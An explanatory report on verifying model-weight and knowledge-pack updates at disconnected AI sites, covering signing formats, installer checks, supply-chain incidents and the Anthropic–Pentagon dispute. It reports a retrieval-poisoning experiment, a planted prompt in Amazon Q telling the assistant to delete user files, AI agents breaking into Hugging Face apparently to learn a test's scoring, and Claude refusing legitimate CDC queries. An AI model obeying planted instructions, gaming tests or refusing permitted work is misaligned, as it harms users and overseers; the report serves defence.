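The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has produced a manifest format called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Its steering group, the IESG, approved draft 33 as a Proposed Standard. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) is draft 37.

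A SUIT manifest describes the files and contains a short series of simple commands, such as copying data, comparing a hash with an expected value or checking the device's model. To install an update, the device verifies the manifest's signature, checks that the update applies to it, fetches the files, installs them and verifies the result. It verifies the installed software again before loading it.

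SUIT's designers had small devices in mind, but two of its features are also useful for updating AI systems on customer premises. The manifest and the update can be combined in a single file, which Moran and colleagues recommend for removable drives. The device also checks compatibility first, so a site can avoid downloading 140 GB of weights that its chips can't run.

SUIT and TUF overlap, but SUIT mainly covers how a single device handles a single update, while TUF mainly covers how a vendor organises its keys and announces new releases. A vendor could use them together by distributing SUIT manifests through TUF.

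### Signing weights split over many files

Developers usually split a large model's weights over many files. A 140 GB model might have 30 weight files of about 4.7 GB each, plus an index of which file holds each part of the network, a settings file, and a tokeniser (the table that turns text into numbers). All of these files affect the model's output.

If the vendor signed each file separately, a site could end up with 29 weight files from version 4 and one from version 3, all with valid signatures. The engine might load the mixture without an error, because the two versions have the same structure. The answers could be nonsense, or slightly worse in a way that nobody notices for weeks.

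The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format and a tool called Model Signing for this problem. The tool computes the hash of every file in the model's folder, writes the names and hashes into one list, and signs the list. The site computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. The old weight file would have the wrong hash, and changing the list to match would make the signature invalid. The tool also reports missing files and, by default, files that aren't on the list.

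The signer can use an ordinary private key or Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, and the service issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links that identity to a new key. It then records the signature in a public log. The vendor has no long-lived private key to guard, and anyone can search the log for signatures under the vendor's identity that the vendor didn't make.

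A disconnected site can check a Sigstore signature if proof of the log entry travels with the model and the site already has Sigstore's public keys. Those keys change occasionally, so someone has to bring the new ones to the site. For a site that gets four update disks a year, an ordinary signing key is probably simpler.

Model Signing doesn't solve the rollback problem. The signature on version 3 stays valid after version 4 comes out, so the site still needs a version number and an expiry date from another source.

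### The site's checks in order

In this invented example, the hospital has driver 5.2 installed and receives version 4 of the weights on a disk, as release 8. The release's manifest combines the functions of TUF's targets, snapshot and timestamp files, which is reasonable when everything arrives together.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Product | Discharge-letter summariser |
| Release number | 8 |
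| Signing key | K2 |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |
| Compatible configurations | Driver 5.2; engine 3.1 or 3.2; at least 160 GB of chip memory |
| Files | 33 names, each with a length and a SHA-256 hash |

The site has release 7 installed. Its clock reads 12 January 2027. Its stored root file, version 2, lists K2 as valid and an older key, K1, as revoked. The installer does the following:

1. **Root key.** It looks for a newer root file on the disk. If it finds version 3, it accepts that file only if enough of the root keys in version 2 and enough of those in version 3 have signed it. A later section covers how vendors replace keys.
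2. **Signature.** It finds K2 in the root file, confirms that K2 is still valid, and checks the manifest's signature with K2 and no other key.
3. **Version.** It compares release 8 with the stored number, 7, and continues because 8 is higher. A disk with release 6 would stop here, however good its signature.
4. **Expiry.** It compares 31 March with the site's clock.
5. **Compatibility.** It reads the driver version, engine version and memory from the machine. If the hospital had skipped driver 5.2, the installer would stop and report why.
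6. **Length and hash.** It copies the 33 files to the machine and hashes those copies. At 500 MB a second this takes just under five minutes.
7. **Recording the new version.** It installs the files and then stores the number 8.

The installer verifies the signature before checking the version and expiry date because, without a verified signature, anyone could have written those values. It leaves hashing until late because that is the slowest check, and the earlier ones need only a few kilobytes of data. It hashes the copies on the machine because someone could alter the disk between the check and the installation.

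The installer has to store the number 8 last, after release 8 is installed. If it stored the number first and the power then failed, it would refuse release 8 on the second attempt. Without a stored number, the site would have no protection against a later rollback attack.

The version check also blocks a legitimate return to release 7 if release 8 summarises badly. The vendor can re-sign the old weights as release 9, or the site can keep both releases installed and switch between them.

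### Eleven test updates on a Raspberry Pi

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested what happens when a site leaves out some of these checks. They ran small Qwen2.5 language models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and cut the software off from the network. The models answered questions from 950 passages of Wikipedia text. Each update was a "knowledge pack" containing the documents and a searchable index of them, accompanied by a signed manifest of hashes.

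The experiment compared two installers using eleven update packs offered to the device. The basic installer accepted a signature from any key in its store and checked the hashes. The layered installer also checked the release number, expiry date, key revocation and compatibility.

| Pack | Basic installer | Layered installer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
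| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with a changed passage | Rejected | Rejected |
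| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed pack with poisoned documents | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic installer let through six of the nine attacks that the layered one stopped. The extra checks increased the time to verify a valid pack only from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. The pack for a different embedding model shows why compatibility matters for documents too. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that the software can find similar passages. Numbers from two different models aren't comparable, so the search could return irrelevant passages without giving an error.

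The researchers' first version of the layered installer had a flaw. Its store held the current key and an older, revoked one. The installer checked whether any stored key matched the signature, then separately checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with the old key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake when reviewing their work, corrected it, added the case to the tests and reran them all. The second step in the hospital's procedure avoids the same mistake by using only K2.

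The poisoned pack was the only attack that neither installer could stop. The researchers chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each one, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and stated a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the new pack with the publisher's real key.

Correct answers fell from 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, or 47%, declined to answer 15, and gave a different answer to one. The software passed the model three passages per question, of which an average of 2.9 were poisoned.

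Checks on the model's answers barely helped. One check withheld an answer if the best passage wasn't similar enough to the question, but the poisoned passages repeated the question and so scored far above the threshold. Other checks looked for the answer in the passages and tested whether a passage supported it. Together these removed one of the 14 planted answers, because they compared answers with documents that were false.

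The 47% figure applies to these 30 questions, chosen because the model got them right. The tests used one small model and one set of documents, and the poisoned passages followed a template that an alert reviewer might have spotted. A more careful attacker could do better. The tests also left out some ways of defeating the layered installer, such as resetting its stored release number or its clock.

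The hospital could compare the text of each new pack with the old one, which here would have revealed 150 additions. It could also repeat questions with known answers before using the pack, though that helps only if those questions include the ones the attacker targeted.

### Full weights, differences, adapters and filter rules

The size of an update affects how soon a site can have it. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Downloading it at 10 megabits a second takes about 31 hours. A vendor can deliver a fix faster by sending a smaller update.

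| Form of update | Example size | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 16 bits each | 140 GB | 31 hours |
| Full weights, 4 bits each | 35 GB | 7.8 hours |
| Differences, if 5% of the weights change | 10.5 GB | 2.3 hours |
| Adapter | 84 MB | 67 seconds |
| Filter rules | 50 KB | Under a second |

A difference file contains only the weights that changed. If 5% of a model's 70 billion weights change, the file holds 3.5 billion new values. Each takes two bytes, plus about one byte for the distance from the last changed weight, for a total of 10.5 GB. Many weights may keep their exact 16-bit values after light retraining, but nearly all of them usually differ in a newly trained model, so a difference file then saves no space.

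An update that contains only the differences between two versions requires the site to start from exactly the right weights. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran, 2022) includes a manifest field for this, the "precursor image digest", which is the hash of the version that must already be installed. A site with a 4-bit copy can't apply differences made for the 16-bit original. The installer should hash the complete weights after applying the changes, because even a genuine difference file produces the wrong weights if applied to a different version. If a vendor's sites run six older versions, it may also have to produce and test six difference files.

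**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the engine combines with the original ones. Suppose one of the model's layers contains a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. A common kind of adapter adds two thin grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, whose product adjusts the large one. Together, the thin grids have 262,144 weights. Adapting 160 such large grids takes about 42 million weights, or 84 MB.

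An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the site can undo the update by removing the adapter. But an adapter works properly only with the model it was made for, so its manifest should include that model's hash. The adapter also needs the same full re-evaluation as new weights, because it can alter any answer.

An update to the filter rules may be a few pages of text. An engineer can read it and can install or remove it within minutes. But the filter can only block or change what matches its rules.

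Feretzakis and Papaspyridis judge that people can audit updates to prompts and policy rules, can partly audit updates to knowledge packs because the documents are readable, and can't audit updates to weights or adapters. It also makes sense for the vendor to prepare the documents, because computing the numbers for the search index took 28.8 minutes on the Raspberry Pi, while checking the finished pack took 4.4 milliseconds.

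### Carrying an update to a disconnected site

Delivering model weights on a disk is often faster than sending them over a slow network. At 100 MB a second, copying 140 GB of weights onto a disk takes 23 minutes and copying them off takes another 23, so a site two hours' drive from the vendor's office could have them in about three hours.

Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* gives the procedure for its air-gapped appliance:

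1. On a connected laptop, the operator downloads a short script and its signature, and checks the script with Google's public key. The command runs the script only if the signature is good.
2. The script downloads the release. It includes the software archive, a start-up disk image and a list of software components, each with its own signature file.
3. The operator copies everything to a USB drive and takes it to an upgrade machine inside the isolated network.
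4. The operator checks the script's signature again on that machine, then runs it to unpack the release.
5. The operator confirms that the unpacked version is the one that they meant to install.
6. The operator signs in with an account that has upgrade permissions and starts the upgrade. One command checks the machine, then upgrades the management software, services, operating systems, network switch and storage in sequence, waiting for each step to finish.
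7. The operator upgrades the servers' firmware separately.

The second signature check can catch changes made on the laptop or the drive after the first check, but this depends on where the inside machine got its public key. In Google Cloud's instructions, the operator writes the key into a file on the laptop. If the operator carried that file across on the same drive, an attacker who controlled the laptop could supply a false key and files signed to match it. To prevent this, the site should load the key when it first installs the system, or compare the key's hash with one the vendor reads out over the phone.

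The version check in the fifth step relies on a person, whose work order may list the wrong version number. An installer that compares the release with a stored number, as in the hospital's procedure, doesn't have that weakness.

A site running AI should install each release on a test machine first, as with any update. It should erase any drive that has been inside the network before the drive leaves, in case it contains patients' letters. The vendor won't know whether the update worked unless the site reports back. A short signed record of the installed hashes is enough, and someone can carry it out on paper.

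Some sites use a data diode, a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at the outer end and only a receiver at the inner end, so data can enter but physically can't leave. The receiving computer can't request lost pieces again, so the sender repeats the data or adds extra information that the receiver can use to rebuild them. The hash check then shows whether the whole file arrived.

### Apple's updatable models

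All these checks run when an update arrives, but a file can change after that. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examines what protects the small models inside Apple's operating systems once they are on the device. Among the 1,137 model files and related items collected for the study, eleven models had a setting that allows software on the device to retrain them. These were copies of three models for different Apple systems, which predict how to display interactions, how much bandwidth a stream will have, and whether a person will use a widget.

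The researchers changed 16 bytes in the interaction model's 208-byte weight file. On seven of eight test inputs, the model's output switched from grouping events to showing the most recent one, and the eighth became a tie. A 64-byte change to the widget model reversed its output on every test input. The system loaded the altered files each time, and the researchers found no check of a model's weights when it is loaded or used.

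An attacker would find this hard to exploit. Apple keeps these models on a sealed part of the disk, which ordinary software can't write to and which the device verifies when it starts. To change the files, Agyemang and colleagues used a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken, meaning they had removed Apple's restrictions. Even an attacker with full administrator rights on a normal iPhone couldn't make the same change. Restarting the test device restored the original behaviour. The researchers ran the models directly and didn't see any Apple feature act on the false predictions. They also assumed that Apple's own updates were authentic, so the study doesn't point to a weakness in how Apple delivers them.

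An on-premises server may not have a sealed disk, and its administrators can usually write to every file. Someone could therefore alter one of the hospital's 33 files after the installer has confirmed that they are all genuine. Hashing the weights whenever the engine loads them would catch this, but would add about five minutes to each restart for 140 GB. Linux's dm-verity feature can also check each block of a read-only disk against known hashes as the machine reads it.

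Models that learn on site need a different arrangement, because their weights stop matching the vendor's hash after the first retraining. Agyemang and colleagues point out that legitimate personalisation and tampering look the same in the weights file. A site that retrains its model can sign each new set of weights with its own key once they pass its tests, and record which vendor release they came from. The engine can then refuse any weights that neither the vendor nor the site has signed.

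## How update channels are attacked and what limits the damage

The installer's checks work as long as the vendor's keys are used to sign only what the vendor meant to release. Attackers have bypassed these checks by taking over a step before signing, and a dishonest vendor could simply sign a malicious update. An attacker's options depend mainly on which part of the update channel they control.

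| The attacker holds | What the site could end up with | What the site would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The network | No updates | An expired timestamp file |
| A download server | An old or mismatched release, if the installer checks only signatures | A release that the installer refuses, or an expired file |
| A developer account | A malicious release that the vendor's own systems publish | Perhaps a version that nobody announced |
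| The build system | A malicious release made from clean source code | Usually nothing during installation |
| The signing key | Any file the attacker can also deliver | A release missing from the vendor's public log, if there is one |
| The vendor | Anything | Only what the site's own tests and monitoring reveal |

### The network and the download server

An attacker on the network can alter an update, but the installer will reject it because the signature check fails. The attacker can also block updates, which the site will notice when its timestamp file expires. Eavesdropping is harder to notice. For example, a hospital's request for driver 5.2 reveals that it still runs driver 5.1, which has a known flaw. Encryption hides the request, but a 140 GB download still suggests that new weights are arriving. At a disconnected site, the courier who carries the update disk can attempt the same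 attacks.

An intruder on the download server can choose what each customer receives and replace any hash published there. If the vendor uses TUF and keeps its more important keys off the server, the intruder can do little more than withhold updates.

Many sites that run open weights get them from Hugging Face, the best-known public host of AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into it during a test of their hacking skills. A site that downloads models from there needs to know whether anyone altered them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This finding gives no particular reason to suspect altered weights, but it doesn't rule them out.

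A site that downloaded a model on or after 11 July, when the attack began, can check its copy by comparing the files with hashes that it or another organisation recorded before then. Checking a signature from the model's developer is better, because the developer's private key was never on Hugging Face's servers.

### A developer account: Amazon Q and LiteLLM

An attacker who takes over a developer's account doesn't need the signing key, because the vendor's release process may sign and publish whatever the account submits.

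In July 2025, an outsider added a change to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant that runs inside a code editor. Amazon's release process packaged the change and published it in version 1.84.0. AWS traced the entry to an access token, a kind of password for programs, that had more permissions than it needed.

The change contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS said a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running, and replaced the version about a week after its release. Users were lucky, since nothing in the channel had stopped the update. A scanner that looks for malicious programs may also miss a few sentences of English. Comparing the old and new prompts, as in the procedure for sorting changes, would have shown the added instructions.

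LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many suppliers through one interface. In March 2026 attackers obtained the credentials for publishing it on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install packages from. They uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which searched a machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions within hours.

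LiteLLM's maintainers believed the credentials had leaked through their build process's security scanner, Trivy, which attackers had compromised earlier. A security tool can therefore expose a vendor to attack if it runs with access to publishing credentials.

A site that checked the project's public source code could have noticed that version 1.82.8 had no matching release there. The maintainers said their official container image was unaffected because it listed an exact version of each component. A site can protect its own software the same way by listing the exact version and hash of every package and installing nothing else. This also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so an engineer has to review the list regularly.

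At the vendor, a second person should approve every source code change and every release. Each publishing token should work for only one task and expire within minutes. These measures matter more as attacks become easier to automate. AI agents have attacked software repositories during tests, and Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious PyPI package from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 systems.

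### The build system: SolarWinds

Reviewing source code can't reveal changes made after the review. SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program.

CrowdStrike, a security company, analysed the attackers' tool in *SUNSPOT* (2021). The tool worked in four steps:

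1. It watched the build machine until a build of Orion began.
2. It replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, after checking that the original was the version it expected, so that the build wouldn't fail.
3. It let the build finish.
4. It put the original file back.

Developers who looked at the source code afterwards saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished program with its real key and distributed it from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments.

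The update would have passed a customer's signature check. It would probably also have passed a short trial on a test machine, because the backdoor waited up to two weeks before acting and stayed inactive if it detected certain security tools. The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

Customers who blocked their Orion server from contacting unfamiliar internet addresses were better protected, because the backdoor needed instructions from outside. The same defence suits an AI server, which usually has little reason to open outside connections, though it takes some work whenever a new tool needs such a connection.

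A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The vendor can then run the build on two separate systems and compare the hashes. In the SolarWinds case, a clean second system would have produced a different hash from the compromised one, and the vendor could have stopped the release. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise both systems in the same way. For extra assurance, a customer or an auditor can run the second build.

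Most software needs work before its builds are reproducible. Compilers often insert the date, a folder name or a random number into the file, and developers have to remove these. The vendor also has to keep old versions of its tools, and an outside builder needs access to the source code, which many vendors won't give.

Repeating a build and comparing the files to detect tampering works for an inference engine but seldom for weights. Retraining a large model could cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of arithmetic would probably produce different weights anyway. Later steps, such as rounding a model to 4 bits or merging an adapter into it, are easier to repeat. They can produce identical files each time if the vendor keeps the software versions and settings the same. Repeating the conversion on a second machine can then confirm that nobody tampered with it, but not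 that the original weights were sound.

### The signing key

An attacker who has the vendor's signing key can sign any file, and the file will pass the site's signature check. The attacker still needs a way to deliver it, such as a compromised server or a swapped disk. The vendor may not notice the theft, because copying a key leaves the original in place.

A signing key is much harder to steal if it is kept offline, as TUF's root keys are, especially in a device that signs files without exposing the key. Someone then has to fetch the device each time something needs signing, which is manageable for four releases a year but impractical for a file that needs a new signature every day.

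Even when the signing key is kept offline, one person or device can still approve any update. Requiring several signers removes that weakness. To illustrate the trade-off between security and availability with invented figures, suppose each signer has a 5% chance of having their key stolen in a given year and is unavailable on 10% of days, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that the vendor can't sign on a given day |
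|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Theft is more likely when any of five people can sign alone than when there is only one signer. Requiring all five to sign would prevent the vendor from issuing an urgent fix on two days out of five. Requiring any three of the five makes both theft and a blocked fix less likely than they are with a single signer.

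In practice the signers aren't fully independent. If all five keep their keys on the same model of device, one flaw could expose every key. Five signers at SolarWinds could also have approved the same compromised file, since each would have trusted the build system's output. At least one signer should therefore compare the file's hash with the hash from a second build before signing.

The simplest arrangement attaches several separate signatures to a release, as TUF does. Some older installers accept only one signature, and for them the vendor can use threshold signing, in which several people each hold a share of one private key. The small RSA key from the first section shows how this can work. The public key was 33 and 3, the private number was 7, and the hash was 4. Split 7 into shares of 3 and 4:

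- The first signer raises 4 to the power 3, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31.
- The second signer raises 4 to the power 4, which gives 256 and a remainder of 25.
- Someone multiplies 31 by 25, which gives 775. The remainder after division by 33 is 16, the same signature as before.

The site checks the signature in the usual way and can't tell that two people were involved. Neither signer ever had the whole key. With real keys the shares are very large random numbers, so a thief can make no practical use of just one. Schemes that need any three of five shares use more complex mathematics, and their software is harder to write correctly than software for separate signatures.

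### A public log of releases

If an attacker signs an update with a stolen key and sends it to a single hospital, the vendor may never see it. A transparency log makes such a targeted release harder to hide. The log is a public list that the operator can add to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The installer refuses any release that comes without proof that it is in the log.

The proof is small even when the log is large. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains at the top. To show that one entry is among eight, the vendor supplies three hashes: those of the neighbouring entry, the neighbouring pair and the other half of the log. The installer combines these with the hash of its own release and checks that the result equals the signed top hash. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes,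 or 640 bytes with SHA-256, so it fits easily on an update disk.

The installer now refuses any release that isn't in the log, so a thief has to log a release to get it installed, and the vendor can see the entry. The vendor has to watch for entries it didn't make, because the log doesn't alert it. A dishonest log operator could also show the hospital a different list from the one everyone else sees. Independent organisations can guard against this by comparing and signing the top hash, and the installer can require their signatures.

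A public log shows when a vendor issues releases, and perhaps for whom. A vendor that makes special versions for an intelligence agency may not want this information to be public. Publishing only hashes hides the contents of the releases but not their timing.

### The vendor itself: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A vendor that wanted to harm a customer would have genuine keys, and its releases would appear in the log like any others. In 2026, the US government accused Anthropic of posing roughly this danger.

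The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In contract talks it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

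The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the government's description of the technical danger changed over the following weeks. In a memo on 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he said the company's leaders were reasonably likely to change Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later argued that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might supply a new version it had deliberately subverted.

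Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that once Claude is running in the department's classified environments, the company has no access to the model, can't see how the department uses it, and has no technical means to disable or change it.

Anthropic's head of public-sector work gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the deployed copy of a model does not change after Anthropic hands it to the department or a main contractor. To change Claude, Anthropic trains a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it, partly by comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

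At a hearing in San Francisco on 24 March, Anthropic's lawyer repeated that the company couldn't alter Claude after deployment, and the government's lawyer did not dispute it. According to S&P Global, the government also conceded that it had no evidence that the company could change Claude on military systems without the department's agreement, but said that an audit was in progress.

The concession is important, but it covers only changes made without consent. A customer can agree to install a new model without knowing everything it learned in training. This part of the government's fear would apply to any vendor of AI models. Ruling for Anthropic in August, Judge Rita Lin similarly wrote that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic in particular. She also noted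 that the government's record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases.

The appeals court took a different view under the second law. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that at the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the idea of a kill switch and said the department was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable." He also thought the model the department would need in three months mattered as much as the one it was using.

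On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the D.C. Circuit case covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the second law doesn't require malice. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought it does, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*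 (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and the California court has permanently blocked the other one.

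Neither ruling found that Anthropic had tampered with an update. Anthropic's statement about access also applies to classified networks, where it hands over a copy of the model. The statement can't be extended to vendor-operated equipment such as an AWS AI Factory, where AWS runs the software and manages the updates, so a customer there needs to establish separately who can change what.

The dispute also involved a more ordinary kind of vendor influence, in which training choices blocked legitimate work without any attack. Part of the evidence in the appeals court was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for government, and Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the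 problem. A hospital can check for such refusals before it installs a new model by testing it with legitimate requests that sound alarming, such as questions about fatal doses.

### Customer approval before installation

The Pentagon's arrangement, in which the customer tests every new model before using it, is the main protection against a vendor the customer can't fully trust. It also helps against stolen keys and compromised build systems, since the test doesn't depend on who altered the file.

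The site can enforce the approval in software by setting its installer to require two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the site's own key. The person responsible signs with the site's key only after the tests. Neither the vendor nor a careless engineer at the site can then install anything alone. On vendor-operated equipment, the customer gets this control only if the contract provides for it and the vendor's system supports it.

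Customer approval takes staff time and slows updates. A small clinic may have nobody who can judge a new model, but it could share the work with other clinics that use the same system. The vendor has to support several versions while customers decide. Approval can also become a formality. An engineer who receives requests every day will soon stop reading them, so sites should reserve careful approval for changes that need a targeted test or a full re-evaluation.

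Testing can't guarantee that a model is safe. A model with a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase will probably pass every ordinary test, as a later section explains. The person who approves an update also has to check any new documents in it, since the poisoned pack in the Raspberry Pi experiment had a valid signature.

### Waiting before installation

A site can also wait a few days before installing a release, in case someone else finds a problem first. How well this works depends on how quickly others find problems.

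| Incident | Time from release to discovery or withdrawal | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Hours | Yes |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | About a week | Barely, if at all |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

Waiting to install updates works best against crude attacks, which people notice quickly. The LiteLLM attack was discovered because a mistake in the malicious code crashed a developer's machine. Waiting also relies on other people installing early. If every customer waited seven days, many problems would appear a week later, except those that automatic scanners or the vendor found in the meantime.

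Waiting to install an update leaves known flaws open. This is a serious problem for security fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the vendor repaired. The risk to a site that hasn't installed a fix can therefore rise from the day the fix is released.

A rough calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that a release is malicious and someone exposes it within seven days, and that a malicious release would do as much damage as an attack through the old flaw. Waiting seven days is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through the flaw during that time is below 1 in 5,000, or about 1 in 35,000 per day.

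- On a server that anyone on the internet can reach, with attack code already in circulation, the daily chance might be 1 in 1,000. Over a week that comes to about 1 in 143, which is 35 times the risk from installing at once. The site should install the fix immediately.
- On the hospital's disconnected machine, an attacker would first have to get a program onto the machine. If the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, it comes to about 1 in 14,000 over a week, and waiting is the safer choice.

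Nobody can estimate these chances precisely for one site, but the two cases differ enough that the decisions would stay the same even if the figures were wrong by a factor of two. The objection is right about exposed systems with a serious known flaw, and much weaker for isolated ones.

Waiting to install an update creates a security risk only if the update fixes a security flaw. New weights often take weeks to test anyway, so the wait adds no delay. The site therefore has reason to ask the vendor to deliver security fixes separately from other updates. For an urgent fix, the site can replace the wait with quicker checks, such as comparing the update's hash with that of a second build and looking for the release in the public log. It should also confirm the urgency by calling the vendor on a number it already has, because an attacker who can publish a false update can also mark it as urgent.

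## Keeping updates available and trustworthy for ten years or more

A site can install an urgent fix only if the vendor still exists, its keys still work and the site's clock is roughly right. Over ten years, any of these conditions can fail. Suppose the hospital with the discharge-letter summariser is in the European Union, bought the system in spring 2026 and plans to use it until 2036. Its site is disconnected, so every repair has to arrive on a disk.

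### 2026: support periods in law and in practice

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, with exceptions such as medical devices, which have their own rules. Article 13 requires manufacturers to handle security flaws for a support period that reflects how long customers can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, or the expected time in use if that is shorter. A vendor that sells a machine for ten years of service would find it hard to justify only five years of support, though it may take into account what competitors offer and how long its suppliers support their components.

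The vendor has to tell buyers the month and year support ends. It also has to keep each security update available for at least ten years after release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A fix released in 2030 would be available until at least 2040, even if support ended in 2033.

These duties begin on 11 December 2027, which is too late for the hospital. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, products placed on the market before that date come under the main rules only if someone substantially modifies them. The hospital should therefore write the same terms into its contract.

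One duty already covers older products. Manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. They must also tell affected customers. Theft of a signing key would probably count as a severe incident, since the definition includes incidents that could lead to malicious code running on a customer's systems.

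The main date may still move. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, argued in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the Act's dates should depend on when the technical standards are ready. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* reports that a July 2026 draft would give the standards bodies two more months for work due that year but leave the Act's own dates alone. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reported that in September the Commission still gave the main date as 11 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed a position on simplifying cyber reporting. It is not yet law, but vendors should watch whether it changes the reporting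 steps.

Published support periods for the parts of an AI system are often much shorter than ten years:

| Part | Published period | What it means for a ten-year machine |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, an operating system | Ten years from May 2025 | One upgrade near the end |
| Nvidia's long-term driver branches for data centres | Three years each | At least three changes of branch |
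| Models on Amazon Bedrock | At least 12 months from launch, with six months' notice of withdrawal | Possibly a new model every year or two |
| Two database services on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | 12 months' notice, ending on 29 June 2027 | One year to move the data |

The last row comes from Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026), which give no end date for the platform or its Gemini models. A site that gets a disk every three months would have about four deliveries in which to finish the database move.

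The periods in the table aren't quite comparable to the Act's minimum, which concerns security fixes for a whole product. A vendor could meet that minimum while replacing the model several times, so a customer that needs the same model for ten years has to ask for that separately.

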